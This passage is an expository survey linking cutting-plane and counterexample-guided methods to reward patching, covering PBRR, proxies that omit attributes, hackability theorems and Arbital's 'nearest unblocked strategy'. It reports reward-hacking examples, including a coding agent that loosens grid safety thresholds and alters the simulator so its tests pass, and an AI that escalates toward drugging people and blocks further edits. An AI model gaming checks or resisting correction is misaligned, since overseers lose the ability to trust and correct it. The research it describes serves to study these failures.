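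For example, suppose we want the largest $x$ between 0 and 2 that satisfies $x^2 \le 2$. The first answer is 2, which breaks the limit, and the tangent to $x^2$ there gives the cut $x \le 1.5$. The next answers are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, which approach the solution, $\sqrt 2$. The loop never reaches it exactly, because every answer is a fraction and $\sqrt 2$ is irrational. Every answer also breaks the limit slightly. In practice, users stop at a chosen tolerance. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2019) describes a version that minimizes a convex function over a closed and bounded convex region and stops when its upper and lower bounds on the best value are close enough.

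Without convexity, a cut can remove the right answer. Suppose the goal is to minimize $x$ between 0.5 and 3, subject to $1 - x^2 \le 0$. The solution is $x = 1$. The method starts at 0.5, where the tangent gives the cut $x \ge 1.25$. The next answer, 1.25, is feasible, so the loop stops after one patch, but that patch has excluded the best solution.

The list of cuts doesn't always have to grow. *Cutting-Plane Methods without Nested Constraint Sets* gives conditions under which cutting-plane methods still converge if the user drops constraints that no longer affect the answer.

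### Blankenship and Falk's method for infinitely many constraints

Some requirements, like the earlier one that a curve must always rise, amount to infinitely many constraints. In general, the problem is to minimize $f(x)$ subject to

$$g(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } y \in Y,$$

where each value of $y$ gives one constraint. Instead of checking a fixed grid of values, Blankenship and Falk's 1976 method lets each failure determine which constraint to add:

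1. Minimize $f$ subject to the constraints listed so far, and call the answer $x_k$.
2. Search all of $Y$ for the constraint that $x_k$ violates most.
3. If the violation is within tolerance, stop. Otherwise, add that constraint to the list and return to step 1.

*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) states the convergence theorem. If the region allowed by the starting constraints is closed and bounded, and both steps are solved exactly, the method either stops at an optimal solution or produces a sequence whose every limit point is optimal. Step 2 is the oracle, and it is much harder than Kelley's. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023) point out in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* that even checking whether a single candidate is feasible requires a global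 search over $Y$. They also note that the method may not produce an exactly feasible point in any finite number of rounds.

With a positive tolerance $\varepsilon$, a counting argument does give a finite bound. Suppose that moving $x$ by a distance $\delta$ changes the value of any constraint by at most $L\delta$. If $x_k$ violates the new constraint by more than $\varepsilon$, so does every point close enough to it, and the constraint excludes everything within $\varepsilon/L$ of $x_k$. Later answers must be at least that far away, and only finitely many points so far apart fit into a bounded region. In $n$ dimensions, with a region of diameter $D$, the number of failures is at most

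$$\left(1 + \frac{2LD}{\varepsilon}\right)^n.$$

The same argument works for Kelley's cuts if the number of exploits in the original bound is replaced with the number of neighborhoods needed to cover the region. If $LD/\varepsilon = 10$, the bound is 21 patches in one dimension, but about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ in ten dimensions.

#### The worst violation may be a poor choice

Turan and colleagues illustrate slow convergence with an example from Mitsos. The goal is to make $x$ as large as possible between 0 and 6, subject to a constraint for every $y$ between 2 and 6. Each constraint in effect prevents $x$ from rising above about $y$. The solution is $x = 2$, which the constraint for $y = 2$ would produce in one step. But when $x = 6$, the most violated constraint has $y$ just below 6 and rules out only a narrow range of values.

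| Round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer $x$ | 6 | 5.81 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 2.88 | 2 |

The method needs 28 rounds because each patch fixes little beyond the failure that prompted it. Turan and colleagues instead look for the constraint that most improves the bound on the best achievable objective value. Finding it exactly may be as hard as solving the original problem, so they use a locally best choice, which greatly reduced the number of rounds on standard test problems. *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (2019) adds extra constraints in anticipation of points not yet on the list and proves quadratic convergence, meaning that near the solution the error in each round is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

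#### A version with penalties

A recent algorithm comes closer to the patch loop, because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Bigi and Tomassini (2026), in *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, minimize

$$f(x) + \rho \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{y \in Y_k} g(x,y)\Bigr),$$

where $Y_k$ is the current list and $\rho$ is the penalty weight. If the answer violates a constraint already on the list, the algorithm multiplies $\rho$ by a fixed factor. It then searches all of $Y$ and adds the most violated constraint. This separates the two kinds of repair: a heavier weight for a listed requirement that the optimizer still breaks, and a new entry for one it has just been found to break. The penalty depends on the largest violation, not the sum, so a longer list does not by itself make the penalty larger.

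Their guarantee concerns *stationary points*, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. A stationary point may not be the best solution, but it is a realistic goal for non-convex problems, where nobody can reliably find global minima. If the algorithm stops, its answer is feasible and stationary for the full problem. If it never stops but the weight stays bounded, every limit point is also feasible and stationary. If the weight grows without limit, the guarantee covers only limit points that meet a regularity condition, which rules out points where small changes can no longer reduce the worst violation. Nocedal and Wright warned that ordinary penalty methods can also get stuck at such points. Each minimization only has to reach a stationary point of the penalized problem, but the search of $Y$ must find a constraint with the largest violation.

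### Counterexample-guided program synthesis

For computer programs, the search for a violation can be exact. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a "sketch", a program with holes in its difficult parts, along with a separate specification of what the program should do. Their system fills the holes in a loop:

1. Find values for the holes that give the right output on every input collected so far.
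2. Search for an input on which the resulting program differs from the specification.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add that input to the collection and return to step 1.

Both searches use SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be true. The method works for *finite programs*, which have inputs of bounded size and always finish within a bounded number of steps. For such programs, the verifier in step 2 finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Each counterexample is a new input that rules out at least one candidate, so the loop must end within as many rounds as there are candidates or inputs, whichever is fewer.

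One of their examples shows how much a single counterexample can rule out. The task is to take a binary word and return a word with a 1 in the position of its rightmost 0 and 0 elsewhere. The sketch is `~(x + a) & (x + b)`, where `~` flips every bit, `&` keeps the 1s that two words share, and $a$ and $b$ are the holes. With four-bit words, there are 256 ways to fill the holes. Suppose the verifier returns the following inputs.

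| Inputs collected | Required output for the newest input | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 256 |
| 0000 | 0001 | 27 |
| 0000, 0111 | 1000 | 5 |
| 0000, 0111, 0001 | 0010 | 2 |
| 0000, 0111, 0001, 0011 | 0100 | 1 |

The last candidate, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, is correct on all 16 possible inputs. No counterexample can remove a correct candidate, because it passes every test. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the loop also ended after only a few SAT problems on realistic tasks. It took about an hour to produce the hardest part of an efficient implementation of AES, a standard encryption method.

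The guarantee disappears if there are infinitely many candidate programs. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, show that the kind of counterexample then affects which programs the method can find. If the method can store unlimited examples but receives only counterexamples smaller than a known correct example, it cannot find some programs it otherwise could. Always returning the smallest counterexample has no such effect, as *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) had already found. A tester who checks only short episodes faces a similar limit to the first case, since some failures may appear only in long ones.

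They also distinguish an oracle that must return a counterexample if the program is wrong from one that may miss a counterexample that exists. If the second kind finds no counterexample, the program may still be wrong. A person or model that inspects a sample of outputs is the second kind.

Even with finitely many candidates, the number of rounds can be large. Jha and Seshia prove that the worst case takes at least as many rounds as the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples a teacher needs to single out any program in the class. If every example distinguishes only one program from the rest, the teaching dimension is almost as large as the number of programs in the class.

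### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Kelley's method, Blankenship and Falk's method, and counterexample-guided synthesis check candidates against a requirement that someone has already written down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses the harder case, where nobody has written down the true reward $r$. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns corrections to the proxy from people's preferences between pairs of episodes.

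It also needs a *reference policy*, such as an existing system or a policy trained on a few demonstrations. The reference doesn't have to be good. It provides something to compare the exploit with. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and the reference policy to collect episodes from each.
3. Ask which episode people prefer in each pair, and add the answers to all earlier ones.
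4. Use all the answers to fit a correction $g_t$, and set the next reward to

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The correction is a neural network that applies to every possible step, including steps nobody has judged. Each new correction replaces the previous one instead of adding another penalty, so later preferences can undo a bad patch.

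#### The three-term loss

Preferences alone leave the correction ambiguous. Suppose the proxy gives an exploit 10 points and a reference episode 6, but people prefer the reference. To put it one point ahead, the correction can subtract 5 from the exploit, add 5 to the reference episode, or do some of each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose among these by minimizing

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr],$$

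where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over episode $\tau$, with later steps discounted.

- $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which is low when the repaired reward agrees with people's preferences.
- The $\lambda_1$ term discourages any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly.
- The $\lambda_2$ term applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and discourages changing the score of the preferred episode.

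In the example, subtracting 5 from the exploit adds nothing to the $\lambda_2$ term, while adding 5 to the reference episode adds $25\lambda_2$. The loss therefore favors penalties for bad behavior over bonuses for the reference. This suits proxies that assign too much reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say covers most known examples of reward hacking. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, in case the proxy has other faults.

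#### The regret bound

*Regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one. PBRR runs two policies per round, so the total regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(J_r(\pi^*) - \tfrac12\bigl[J_r(\pi_t^1) + J_r(\pi_t^2)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected true return and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that for one variant of PBRR this total grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it can take four times as many rounds. The bound matches an earlier preference-learning method up to constants, but it doesn't guarantee a final round or say which policy to keep.

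The proof assumes that the true return is a linear function of known features of each episode and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires extra exploration, so the variant keeps a set of policies that could still be the best. It compares the current policy with the reference only if both are in that set and the comparison is nearly as informative as any other available. Otherwise, it runs the two policies whose comparison would be most informative.

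The bound doesn't apply to the main experiments, because they leave out this extra exploration, which is intractable for complex rewards. A version that runs the reference policy every round can't satisfy the bound unless the reference is already optimal, because each round adds the reference's shortfall to the total.

The researchers tested the variant with exploration on three tiny random problems, each with 729 possible policies. Training ran for 50,000 rounds, and regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$ in the second half. They used a narrower confidence margin than the theorem specifies, because a margin that is too wide never eliminates any policy. So the test supports the predicted rate but doesn't confirm the theorem's constants.

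#### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

A separate result, Theorem 4.3, covers PBRR without the extra exploration. If the policy trained on the repaired reward is the same in two consecutive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's:

$$\pi_t = \pi_{t-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J_r(\pi_t) \ge J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The theorem assumes that training finds an optimal policy for each repaired reward, that people compare every possible pair of episodes from the trained and reference policies, and that they always prefer the one with less regret. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with every preference. In the proof, people have already compared all the policy's episodes with the reference's, because the policy hasn't changed since the previous round. None of its episodes is worse than any of the reference's under the repaired reward, because the policy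 is optimal for that reward. The repaired reward agrees with people's preferences, so the same holds under the true reward.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing or that the final policy is the best one. It also doesn't bound how many rounds stopping might take. The example below uses invented numbers and follows the pattern of one in the paper. A policy picks one of four options, and the reference always picks B.

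| Option | True value | Original proxy score | Score after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **10** | 2 |
| B (reference) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 8 | **8** |
| D | 9 | 6 | 6 |

In round 1 the policy picks A. People prefer B, so the correction lowers A's score. In round 2 the policy picks C, which people prefer to B. The proxy already ranks C above B, so nothing changes and the policy stays at C forever. C satisfies the theorem, because 5 is more than 3, but nobody compares it with D. If the designer considers C an exploit, the loop has settled on an exploit that is better than the reference.

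Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that, under two published definitions, reward hacking is "resolved" once the policy stops changing. As they apply them, both definitions compare the trained policy only with the reference. Their conclusion is a much narrower claim than convergence on the intended behavior, and it means little if the reference is poor.

### How well does the repair work in practice?

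The researchers tested PBRR in four simulated environments in which reward hacking was already known to occur.

| Environment | Exploit of the original proxy | Source of the reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low, because the proxy ignores their political cost | Imitation of real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Saves money on insulin and hospital visits at the expense of the patient's health | Imitation of a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
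| Traffic | Blocks a highway on-ramp to raise average speed | Imitation of a few simulated human drivers | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Training on only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

They compared it with five alternatives. One optimized the original proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and collected no preferences. Two learned a new reward entirely from preferences, one with the same penalty and one without. The other two corrected the proxy, as the researchers' method did, but used only the standard preference loss, again one with the penalty and one without. They also trained a policy on the true reward to show what was achievable.

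After two corrections, PBRR performed substantially better than every alternative in three environments. In the fourth, traffic, it matched the method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments and outperformed its reference policy in each. With nine independent runs per method, its advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic. Once PBRR had begun collecting preferences, no alternative was significantly better in any environment.

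The tomato task shows why the comparisons matter. The correction method without a reference compared only episodes from its own policy, which headed straight for the sprinkler, so it learned to value the few tomatoes along the way and never explored the rest. PBRR without the two extra loss terms added so much reward to the steps in reference episodes that the policy copied the reference and ignored the other tomatoes.

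PBRR also worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network. Theorem 4.3 guarantees almost nothing in that case, so it can't be the main explanation for the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the success to the reference policy's coverage of different states and actions, not its quality. The proxy still had to contain some useful information, since PBRR failed on the tomato task when they replaced the proxy with a random network.

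A computer that knew the true reward generated all the preferences, with some random errors. A slight increase in noise made no difference on the tomato task, but doubling the noise setting reduced performance. People may also make systematic errors, such as failing to notice that the tomatoes are dry. These would be more damaging because extra comparisons wouldn't average them out.

#### The glucose case

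Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, for longer than during the repairs. In the traffic and pandemic environments, performance stayed the same or improved. In the glucose environment, it was near-optimal at first but deteriorated with substantially more training. The repaired reward stayed fixed throughout, so the good policy found with less training must not have maximized it.

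This matches exploit D in the earlier five-program example, which a weak search misses and a stronger one finds. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. The patch therefore depends on the amount of optimization and gives no assurance about a stronger optimizer. They didn't collect new preferences on the deteriorating policies, so further rounds might have repaired the reward again.

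### Sufficient conditions for the loop to end

A loop that adds one constraint per failure ends with an acceptable solution if the optimizer solves each round's problem and three other conditions hold:

1. If the optimizer's answer is unacceptable, the finder always identifies a violation in it.
2. Each new constraint rules out that failure and others like it, but never the best intended behavior.
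3. A finite number of such constraints covers every failure that could win, or every one worse than a chosen tolerance.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a loop can also end well by luck. The methods meet them in different ways.

| Method | Finder | Why constraints are safe | Why failures run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | Calculation at one point | Tangents never exceed a convex function | Bounded region and a tolerance |
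| Blankenship–Falk | Global search over all constraints | Each one is part of the requirement | Bounded region, continuity and a tolerance |
| Program synthesis | Exact verifier | A correct program passes every test | Finitely many programs or inputs |
| PBRR, Theorem 4.3 | Error-free comparison with the reference | The repaired reward must agree with every preference | No proof that they do |

If the finder misses violations, the loop can stop too early. If constraints are too narrow, it may run too long to be practical, and if they are too broad, it can stop at the wrong answer, as in the example that ended at 1.25.

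The first three methods also start with a complete requirement that the finder can check, which reward designers usually lack. The loop only discovers which parts of that requirement the optimizer will violate. A designer who patches a reward has to work out the requirement from the failures. Automatic penalty writers for language models use another model for this, and that model can overlook an exploit or describe it too broadly. Some impossibility results show that in certain settings no amount of patching is enough.

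## When does patching fail however long it continues?

A designer can inspect every result carefully, patch every exploit that turns up, and still never reach the intended behavior. There are several possible causes:

- New exploits keep outscoring honest work, so the list of patches never becomes complete.
- The score omits something that matters, and no available patch can measure it.
- The patched score still ranks some policies in the wrong order.
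- Each patch blocks a symptom and leaves its cause in place.
- The patches suit one learning algorithm and fail with another.

### Exploits that never run out

Suppose the honest program again scores 8 and is worth 8, but there are now infinitely many exploits. Exploit $n$ scores $8 + 1/n$ and is worth 0. Each patch subtracts 5 points from one exploit.

| Patches so far | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999,999 |
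|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 9 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.01 | 8.000001 |
| Winner's worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winning score converges to 8, the honest program's score, but the winner is always an exploit. The inspector catches every one, and no patch penalizes the honest program. The loop fails only because no finite number of these patches covers every exploit that could win.

A tolerance doesn't help here, because a useless program can score almost the same as a good one. After 100 patches, the winner leads the honest program by less than 0.01 but is still worthless. In Kelley's method, by contrast, an answer that barely violates the constraint is nearly acceptable.

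A detector for the whole family of exploits would end the loop in one round. So would a bonus of 1.1 for the honest program, since no exploit outscores it by more than 1. Real systems also have a limited output length, so the number of exploits is finite, but there can still be far too many to patch one at a time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that very capable agents can fail in too many ways to list, although a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

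Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe score must contain:

$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $p$ is the level of value that counts as safe, and $q$ is slightly above the value an agent would produce by maximizing an arbitrary score. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The *attainability* $\alpha$ is the highest of these averages. If $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $\alpha$ is also one in a billion, the score needs at least 4 billion bits (about 500 megabytes), or 4 million patches at 1,000 bits each. The bound is high because most safe outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the designer has to identify very many of them.

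The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows outcomes to form clusters of equal value, and $\alpha$ then refers to reaching a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But a broad cluster such as "the grid runs normally and nobody gets hurt" may be attainable in almost every environment, which would put $\alpha$ near 1 and lower the bound to about 4 bits. Patches also don't have to supply all the information, since a reward model built on a language model already contains a lot of information about what people want.

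#### Weaker optimization

The endless example also assumes that the optimizer always picks the highest score, however small its lead. If training instead penalizes drift from the starting model, each program's probability at the optimum is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty.

Suppose the starting model produces the honest program with probability 90% and exploit 1 with probability 1%, and the other exploits share the remaining 9%. If $\beta = 0.1$, the honest program's share falls below 0.5% without patches. After 100 patches it is at least 89%, because the best remaining exploit's lead is too small to raise its probability much. As patching continues, the unpatched exploits' combined starting probability shrinks toward zero, so the policy becomes almost entirely honest. Patching works for this optimizer,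 even though the highest-scoring program is still an exploit. With $\beta = 0.001$, however, exploit 101's lead multiplies its odds against the honest program by about 20,000.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result. However few bits a score can contain, some score, optimized to the right level, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem assumes that some of the policies tied for best in advance turn out better than others, and it doesn't give the designer a way to find the right level of optimization.

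### A score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a proxy objective that covers only some of what the designer cares about. The state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility $U$ increases with each of them. Limited resources force trade-offs, expressed as the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute. A robot steadily improves the proxy, which depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering one frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

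Their central theorem gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes eventually pushes utility to or below any level the designer names, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for every increasing proxy of this kind exactly when the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or undesirable.

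For example, suppose there are two attributes with $x + y \le 0$ and utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so each further drop in an attribute lowers utility by more than the last. The best state is $x = y = 0$, with a utility of −2. If the proxy is $x$ alone and $y$ can fall to −5, the robot ends at $x = 5$, $y = -5$, with a utility of about −148. If $y$ can fall to −10, utility drops to about −22,000, and with no lower limit on $y$, utility can fall indefinitely.

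The damage may come only after a period of improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. If the two omitted attributes then fall together, utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero. A designer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

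This theorem concerns a fixed proxy, so it doesn't rule out successful patching. A designer who adds each missing attribute after noticing its decline needs at most $L - J$ additions. Patching fails permanently if the proxy can't include all the attributes, for instance because nobody can measure one of them. A similar problem arises when a detector can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones, because any penalty based on it then applies to both or neither.

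#### Updates and limits on impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that one way to avoid the loss is to require the robot to leave all omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But it is hard to make a robot preserve attributes that nobody has listed for it.

The other way is for the designer to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of something omitted for a tiny gain in the proxy before the designer can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never sacrifices more than its proxy gain requires. The designer then includes the $J$ attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

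$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute $i$. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, utility keeps rising until the top $J+1$ sensitivities are equal. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two with about 0.07. All four reach 0.1 when the attributes equal 5, so the designer knows to stop there, at the best possible total. In general, updates alone may stop short of the optimum. They reach it if the robot also leaves omitted attributes unchanged and the designer always pairs the most and least sensitive ones.

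These updates differ from accumulating penalties because the designer can drop attributes as well as add them. The designer must also know how much every attribute currently matters. The updates solve the problem of a proxy that includes too few attributes, but not the problem of discovering which attributes belong in it.

#### Does more evaluation coverage help?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that use tools. They divide the quality of an agent's work into dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only some. The agent has limited effort to spend, and its behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on preferences it has already absorbed from the designer. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated dimensions, at least when effort improves every dimension in the same way.

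Putting too little effort into an unevaluated dimension may cause only a small loss. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of effort, and only one is evaluated. If the evaluation and the absorbed preferences have equal influence, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated dimension instead of 50%, and loses about 5% of the achievable value.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow with the number of tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If half of all pairs interact, there are 2,575 dimensions to evaluate with 100 tools and about 250,000 with 1,000 tools. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 19% of the total in the first case and 2% in the second. As tools are added, coverage tends to zero unless evaluation effort grows at least with the square of the number of tools.

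Their conclusion that distortion must grow too doesn't follow from their model, because distortion depends on how the reward is distributed as well as on coverage. With many equally important dimensions and the same assumptions as before, evaluating a third of them loses about 6% of the achievable value, while evaluating 2% loses only 1%. An evaluation that covers almost nothing draws little effort away from the rest. But if the same total reward is concentrated on fewer dimensions, the loss rises from 18% to 73%.

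They also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. But a score equal to the true value would give every dimension the right weight. The designer needs a score that responds correctly to each dimension, which can be hard to build but doesn't require a separate number for each one.

### Proxies that misrank some policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard for a safe proxy. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

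$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy can never reduce the true value. Ties are allowed.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because the uncounted kitchen is never worth more than a counted room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

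The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing raises the proxy value from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes some policy and all its slight variations, two rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected total is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards weight these rates differently, some small change in behavior usually raises one total and lowers the other. The result covers the set of all stochastic policies, and it still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones.

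The result is more encouraging with a finite set of policies, where every reward has another that is unhackable with respect to it but neither equivalent to it nor trivial. To find one, gradually change the original reward until two policies are tied and about to switch order. A tie doesn't count as hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit rates must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes the policies must rank them in one order or its exact reverse, so it can't tie some while still distinguishing others.

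#### Hackable but harmless

Neither theorem settles whether patching works, because a hackable proxy can still have the right optimum. In the four-program example, the final patched scores are 8 for the honest program and 5, 4.5 and 4 for the exploits. Always choosing exploit A has a patched score of 5 and is worth 0, while choosing the honest program 10% of the time and exploit C otherwise scores 4.4 and is worth 0.8. The patched reward ranks these two strategies in the wrong order, so it is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The loop has still succeeded, because the honest program has the highest patched score.

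The theorem matters more if training may stop before reaching the maximum, since improvement on the proxy can then come with a temporary or permanent loss of true value. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because they couldn't assume that reinforcement learning finds the optimum. They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, because it counts complicated behaviors with a low proxy score and high true value even though training is unlikely to find them. They suggest ignoring small differences in true value, or weighting each misranked pair by how likely training is to encounter it.

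*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition of hackability. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if optimizing it produces a policy worse than the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this as one of their two definitions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a policy against a set of plausible proxies instead of repairing one. The policy then no longer depends on a single list of patches, but the true reward must correlate well enough with the proxies to belong in the set.

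*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the negative result to agents that plan or train in a simulation. Even with a correct reward, errors in the simulation can make a worse policy look better. On large policy sets, some reversal of this kind is essentially unavoidable unless the simulation ranks every policy correctly or makes them all look equal. The conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward for finite policy sets don't guarantee a useful unexploitable simulation. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which no reversal exceeds a chosen tolerance. A penalty on the reward can discourage one exploit, but repairing the simulation addresses the cause.

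### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more informal reason to expect patches to fail. His entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine, then to researching an unlisted drug. After they penalize giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build another machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch blocks one way of producing drug-induced happiness, but that happiness still raises the AI's score.

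If a penalty blocks the best option $X$, the new optimum is often a close variant $X'$ that avoids the penalty and scores nearly as well. This happened with the digital organisms that learned to play dead, because fast replication remained an advantage after each fix.

The loop can end even if the optimizer moves to the nearest variant after each patch. Suppose a single number $x$ describes a behavior, exploits score $10 - |x - 7|$, and honest work scores 8. Every exploit with $x$ between 5 and 9 beats honest work. If each patch blocks everything within 0.5 of the latest winner, the first patch covers a range of 1. Each later winner appears just outside the blocked range, so its patch adds only 0.5. The loop therefore ends after seven patches, while a designer who knew the whole range could have covered it with four.

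Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to keep recurring:

1. The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that favors close variants of the blocked option.
2. The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every relevant variant.
3. The AI has no exact definition of what is valuable in that domain.

The second condition doesn't hold in tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square. The third doesn't hold in chess, because the rules define checkmate exactly. A strong chess program therefore doesn't need a growing list of forbidden moves, though a weak one might still move its queen from one bad square to another when a programmer forbids the first.

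In practice, the second condition depends on how well detectors generalize. Arbital argues that a few labeled examples are unlikely to cover everything people mean by "low-value", since a simple word can stand for a very complicated boundary. The word "poison" is simple, but the set of poisonous molecules has no simple description. Language models have weakened this argument somewhat, because a detector built on one can apply a concept such as drugging people to cases nobody listed. But the detector's judgments are another proxy, and an optimizer can search for their errors.

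The story also relies on the AI gaining new options between patches. With a fixed set of options, the programmers might have finished patching. In Arbital's version, the AI eventually becomes able to prevent further edits, so the patching stops before it is complete. According to the entry, the story could end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them or resisted correction.

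Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed with the argument in the comments but doubted that it described systems people would build. He thought maximizing a goal minus an ad hoc penalty looked "totally doomed", so he expected sensible developers to choose other designs. Developers have since trained language models with such penalties, though they often limit the training and also penalize drift from the starting model. Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement might be over whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected even Christiano's preferred designs to do so at some point.

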